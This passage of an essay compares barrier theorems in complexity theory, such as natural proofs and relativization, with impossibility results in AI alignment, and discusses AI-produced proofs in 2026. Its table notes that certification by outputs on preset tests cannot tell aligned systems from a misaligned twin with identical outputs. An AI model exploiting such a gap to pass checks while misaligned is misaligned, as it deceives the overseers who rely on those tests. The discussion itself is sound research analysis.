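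| Debate | Settle fragile arguments with few questions | Checkers that use human judgement only by asking | A second person with a few different opinions | None | Sturdier arguments | A protocol comes close to the limit |
| Agreement | Agree on *M* objectives cheaply | Every protocol in the model | About *MN*² log(1/ε) bits | None | Fewer objectives | Limit stands |
| Certification | Quickly certify all aligned systems and no others | Procedures that see only outputs on preset tests | A misaligned twin with the same outputs | None | Read the weights, or reject some safe systems | Limit stands |

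The bound on agreement is closer to an impossibility result than to a barrier, because it covers every protocol that the agents in its model could use. The other theorems all leave some methods open.

### Limits on proofs and limits on algorithms

Seven of the twelve theorems use a substitute model, which shows researchers what kind of fact a successful method needs. The other five directly calculate how much a method can achieve, so they give a number instead.

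Such a numerical limit can also answer questions other than the one it was proved for. The tensor for multiplying *n*×*n* matrices has sides of length *n*², so rank methods cannot prove that more than 8*n*² multiplications are needed, and therefore cannot show that the exponent is above 2. OpenAI's lower bound of *n*^(9/4)/2 exceeds 8*n*² once *n* is greater than 65,536, so its proof had to use more than a comparison of ranks.

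A fast algorithm for a problem is the strongest barrier to proving that the problem is hard. Aaronson calls algorithms the "ultimate barriers to lower bounds". The 3SAT algorithms of October 2026 ruled out any proof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, whatever the method. Similarly, a lower bound rules out any algorithm that would beat it. The limit of 2.16805 for Coppersmith–Winograd tensors no longer matters now that the matrix multiplication exponent is known to be 9/4, because no algorithm could have reached an exponent that low.

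### Assumptions, models and exact targets

Natural proofs is the only barrier in the table that depends on an unproved statement about computation. If someone found a fast way to break every pseudorandom generator, the barrier would disappear, although this alone would not prove that 3SAT needs large circuits.

The four alignment theorems instead depend on simplified models, which treat a person as, for example, a reward function and a planner, or a fixed set of answers to questions. Mathematics cannot show that such a model is wrong. If real people don't fit the model, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to them.

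The alignment theorems also address different problems, while the three barriers for P versus NP all concern the same question. A proof of P ≠ NP has to avoid relativization and algebrization, and a proof through circuits must also avoid natural proofs. In alignment, a method that gets past one limit may not help with another. Reading a network's weights could help certify a system, but it would not reduce the number of bits that agents must exchange to agree on their goals.

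The mathematical cases have exact targets, but an exact statement can still differ from the problem people had in mind. Charles Fefferman's official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem, written in 2000, allows an outside force in the parts about blowup. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts had been thinking of a fluid without one, and he describes OpenAI's blowup, which uses a force, as exploiting a loophole. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, said in September that OpenAI had settled the official problem but not the main one. Diego Córdoba, whose own work used forces, replied that every fluid we know of is under some outside force.

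Mathematicians could see exactly what the forced result left open, because the unforced problem had a precise statement. Alignment has no agreed problem statement to compare a mathematical model with, so it is harder to tell what a theorem about the model leaves out.

### Barriers and the truth of the target

Some of the targets in the table turned out to be true and others false, so a barrier is poor evidence about whether its target is true.

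Researchers also prove barriers for statements they already know to be true. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) gives an example involving BQP, the class of problems that quantum computers can solve in polynomial time. BQP is contained in PSPACE, which equals IP, so every problem in BQP has an interactive proof. In 2026, Adam Bouland and colleagues constructed an oracle relative to which this is false, although the theorem still holds without the oracle.

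Experts often judged the likely answer by other signs. Gasarch wrote in Computational Complexity that the August bound of 2.37117 on the matrix multiplication exponent was too ugly to be optimal, but that 2.25 was pretty enough to be. Aaronson had doubted his colleagues' confidence that the exponent was 2, because he saw no strong argument for 2 or for anything larger.

Barriers may be a better guide to how hard a problem is, but the evidence from 2026 is mixed. P versus NP has three barriers and is still open. In June, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity that there was a "huge chasm" between the combinatorial problem that AI had just solved and the Millennium problems. AI helped solve the Navier–Stokes problem three months later and the Riemann hypothesis in November. In December, Fortnow was still pessimistic about P versus NP, and in Computational Complexity he compared using language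 models on it to sending cavemen to the moon.

The exponent of matrix multiplication shows the risk of relying on such estimates. Rank methods could not have proved a lower bound above 2, but OpenAI proved such a bound less than two months after it found the matching algorithm.

### Whether barriers guided the solvers

A correct solution avoids every valid barrier, even if the person or AI system that found it had never heard of any. The 2026 proofs lie outside the excluded classes, but this does not show that barriers guided anyone. Better evidence would be a solver's own account, or a change of direction soon after a barrier appeared.

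There is evidence from earlier decades that barriers can guide the search for proofs. Beigel, Reingold and Spielman chose their problem partly because nobody had found an oracle that ruled out a relativizing proof. For the proofs of 2026, experts have mostly worked out the connection with barriers afterwards. For example, when Aaronson could not yet say how the proofs of VP ≠ VNP avoid an algebraic version of relativization, a reader asked whether such a version even exists. If experts were still unsure what this barrier was, it probably did not guide the search.

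OpenAI's *reasoning walkthroughs* give a little evidence about how its systems search. Their chapters on lower bounds for the permanent have headings about particular arguments and where they failed. According to one heading, arguments using a geometric quantity called Newton volume "lost control of matching faces", and the next heading is about a different construction. A chapter on formulas mentions a "division barrier". The headings suggest that the systems tried an argument, found the step that failed and replaced it. Such a search can succeed without a theorem about a whole class of methods.

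Matrix multiplication is the best candidate for a case where progress came from a direction that a barrier result had suggested. Christandl and colleagues had shown that the usual tensors could not bring the exponent down to 2, and OpenAI then made progress with different ones, from polynomial multiplication. But the theorem did not single out polynomial multiplication, and a broad search might have tried it even without the theorem.

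For Navier–Stokes, the closest thing to a change of direction came after a new barrier in September 2026. Howlett reports that nine days after OpenAI announced its result, three mathematicians proved that OpenAI's method could never produce a blowup without a force. By November, Alpöge and Buckmaster, whose own September proofs also used forces, had found an unforced blowup by a different method.

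Tao had called the method they switched to the more "mainstream" one before the new barrier appeared, so the barrier may not have redirected them, although the timing suggests it did. Their September proofs had followed a positive example, the staged method of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

Experts influenced the choice of problems. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that many of them saw VP ≠ VNP as a prerequisite for settling P versus NP, and that AI companies seem particularly keen to settle that question. Polynomials were a natural place to start because mathematicians have more tools for them than for logical formulas.

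How much a barrier helps also depends on how much effort a failed attempt wastes. A mathematician might spend ten years improving an algorithm that uses the wrong tensor, while an AI company can try many routes at once and accept that most will fail. According to Computational Complexity, the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October contain solutions to 372 major open problems, fewer than a tenth of those it had given its AI. Barriers might have saved some of the effort spent on the rest, though many of those problems have no proven barriers.

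### Rejecting wrong proofs

A more modest view is that barriers mainly help people reject wrong proofs quickly. The 1975 oracle that makes P and NP equal provides a test for claimed proofs of P ≠ NP, and a reader could have used Tao's averaged equation in the same way to test a proof that fluids stay smooth. For a direct limit, a reader only has to compare the claimed bound with the limit. For example, a rank argument claiming that matrix multiplication takes more than 8*n*² multiplications must contain an error.

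The natural proofs barrier is less conclusive. A natural proof that 3SAT needs large circuits might be correct, but most readers would look for an error first, because the proof would break pseudorandom generators that cryptographers have failed to break after decades of trying.

The test can only rule proofs out, since a proof can avoid every known barrier and still be wrong. The reader also has to be careful about what the barrier excludes. A reader who rejected every proof that used diagonalization would have rejected Williams's lower bound for ACC⁰ and both proofs of VP ≠ VNP.

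Computer-checked proofs have made this test less important for finished work. In June, Fortnow advised readers of Computational Complexity not to waste time on a formal approach to P versus NP using Lean. He said he could not get an AI to write a complete Lean proof even of the simple fact that P is closed under complement (swapping the yes and no answers to a problem in P gives another problem in P). Five months later, Anthropic's model translated its proof of VP ≠ VNP into Lean. Aaronson now assumes that any proof released directly by OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he learns otherwise.

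A barrier can rule out a plan before anyone spends months on the details, whereas Lean can check a proof only after someone has written it out in full. Aaronson expects that understanding the new solutions may take years. A barrier can also help people understand a long proof that Lean has already accepted, because a step that fails in the substitute model is a good place to look for the new idea.

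Arguments about alignment are usually informal, so Lean cannot check them, but readers can test them against a substitute model. If someone argues that an AI system will learn what people want just by watching them, a reader can ask whether the same argument would apply equally to the imaginary chess player who makes identical moves but wants to lose.
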